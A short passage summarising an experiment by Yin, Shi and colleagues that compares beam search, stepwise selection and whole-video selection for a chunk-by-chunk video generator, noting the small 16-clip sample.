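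Yin, Shi and colleagues got mixed results on another chunk-by-chunk generator, with budgets of up to 16. Beam search gave the best three-dimensional reconstruction, and choosing at every step gave the best VBench trend. But selecting among whole videos scored best on the reward that guided all three searches. The test used only 16 clips, so these differences could easily be due to chance.
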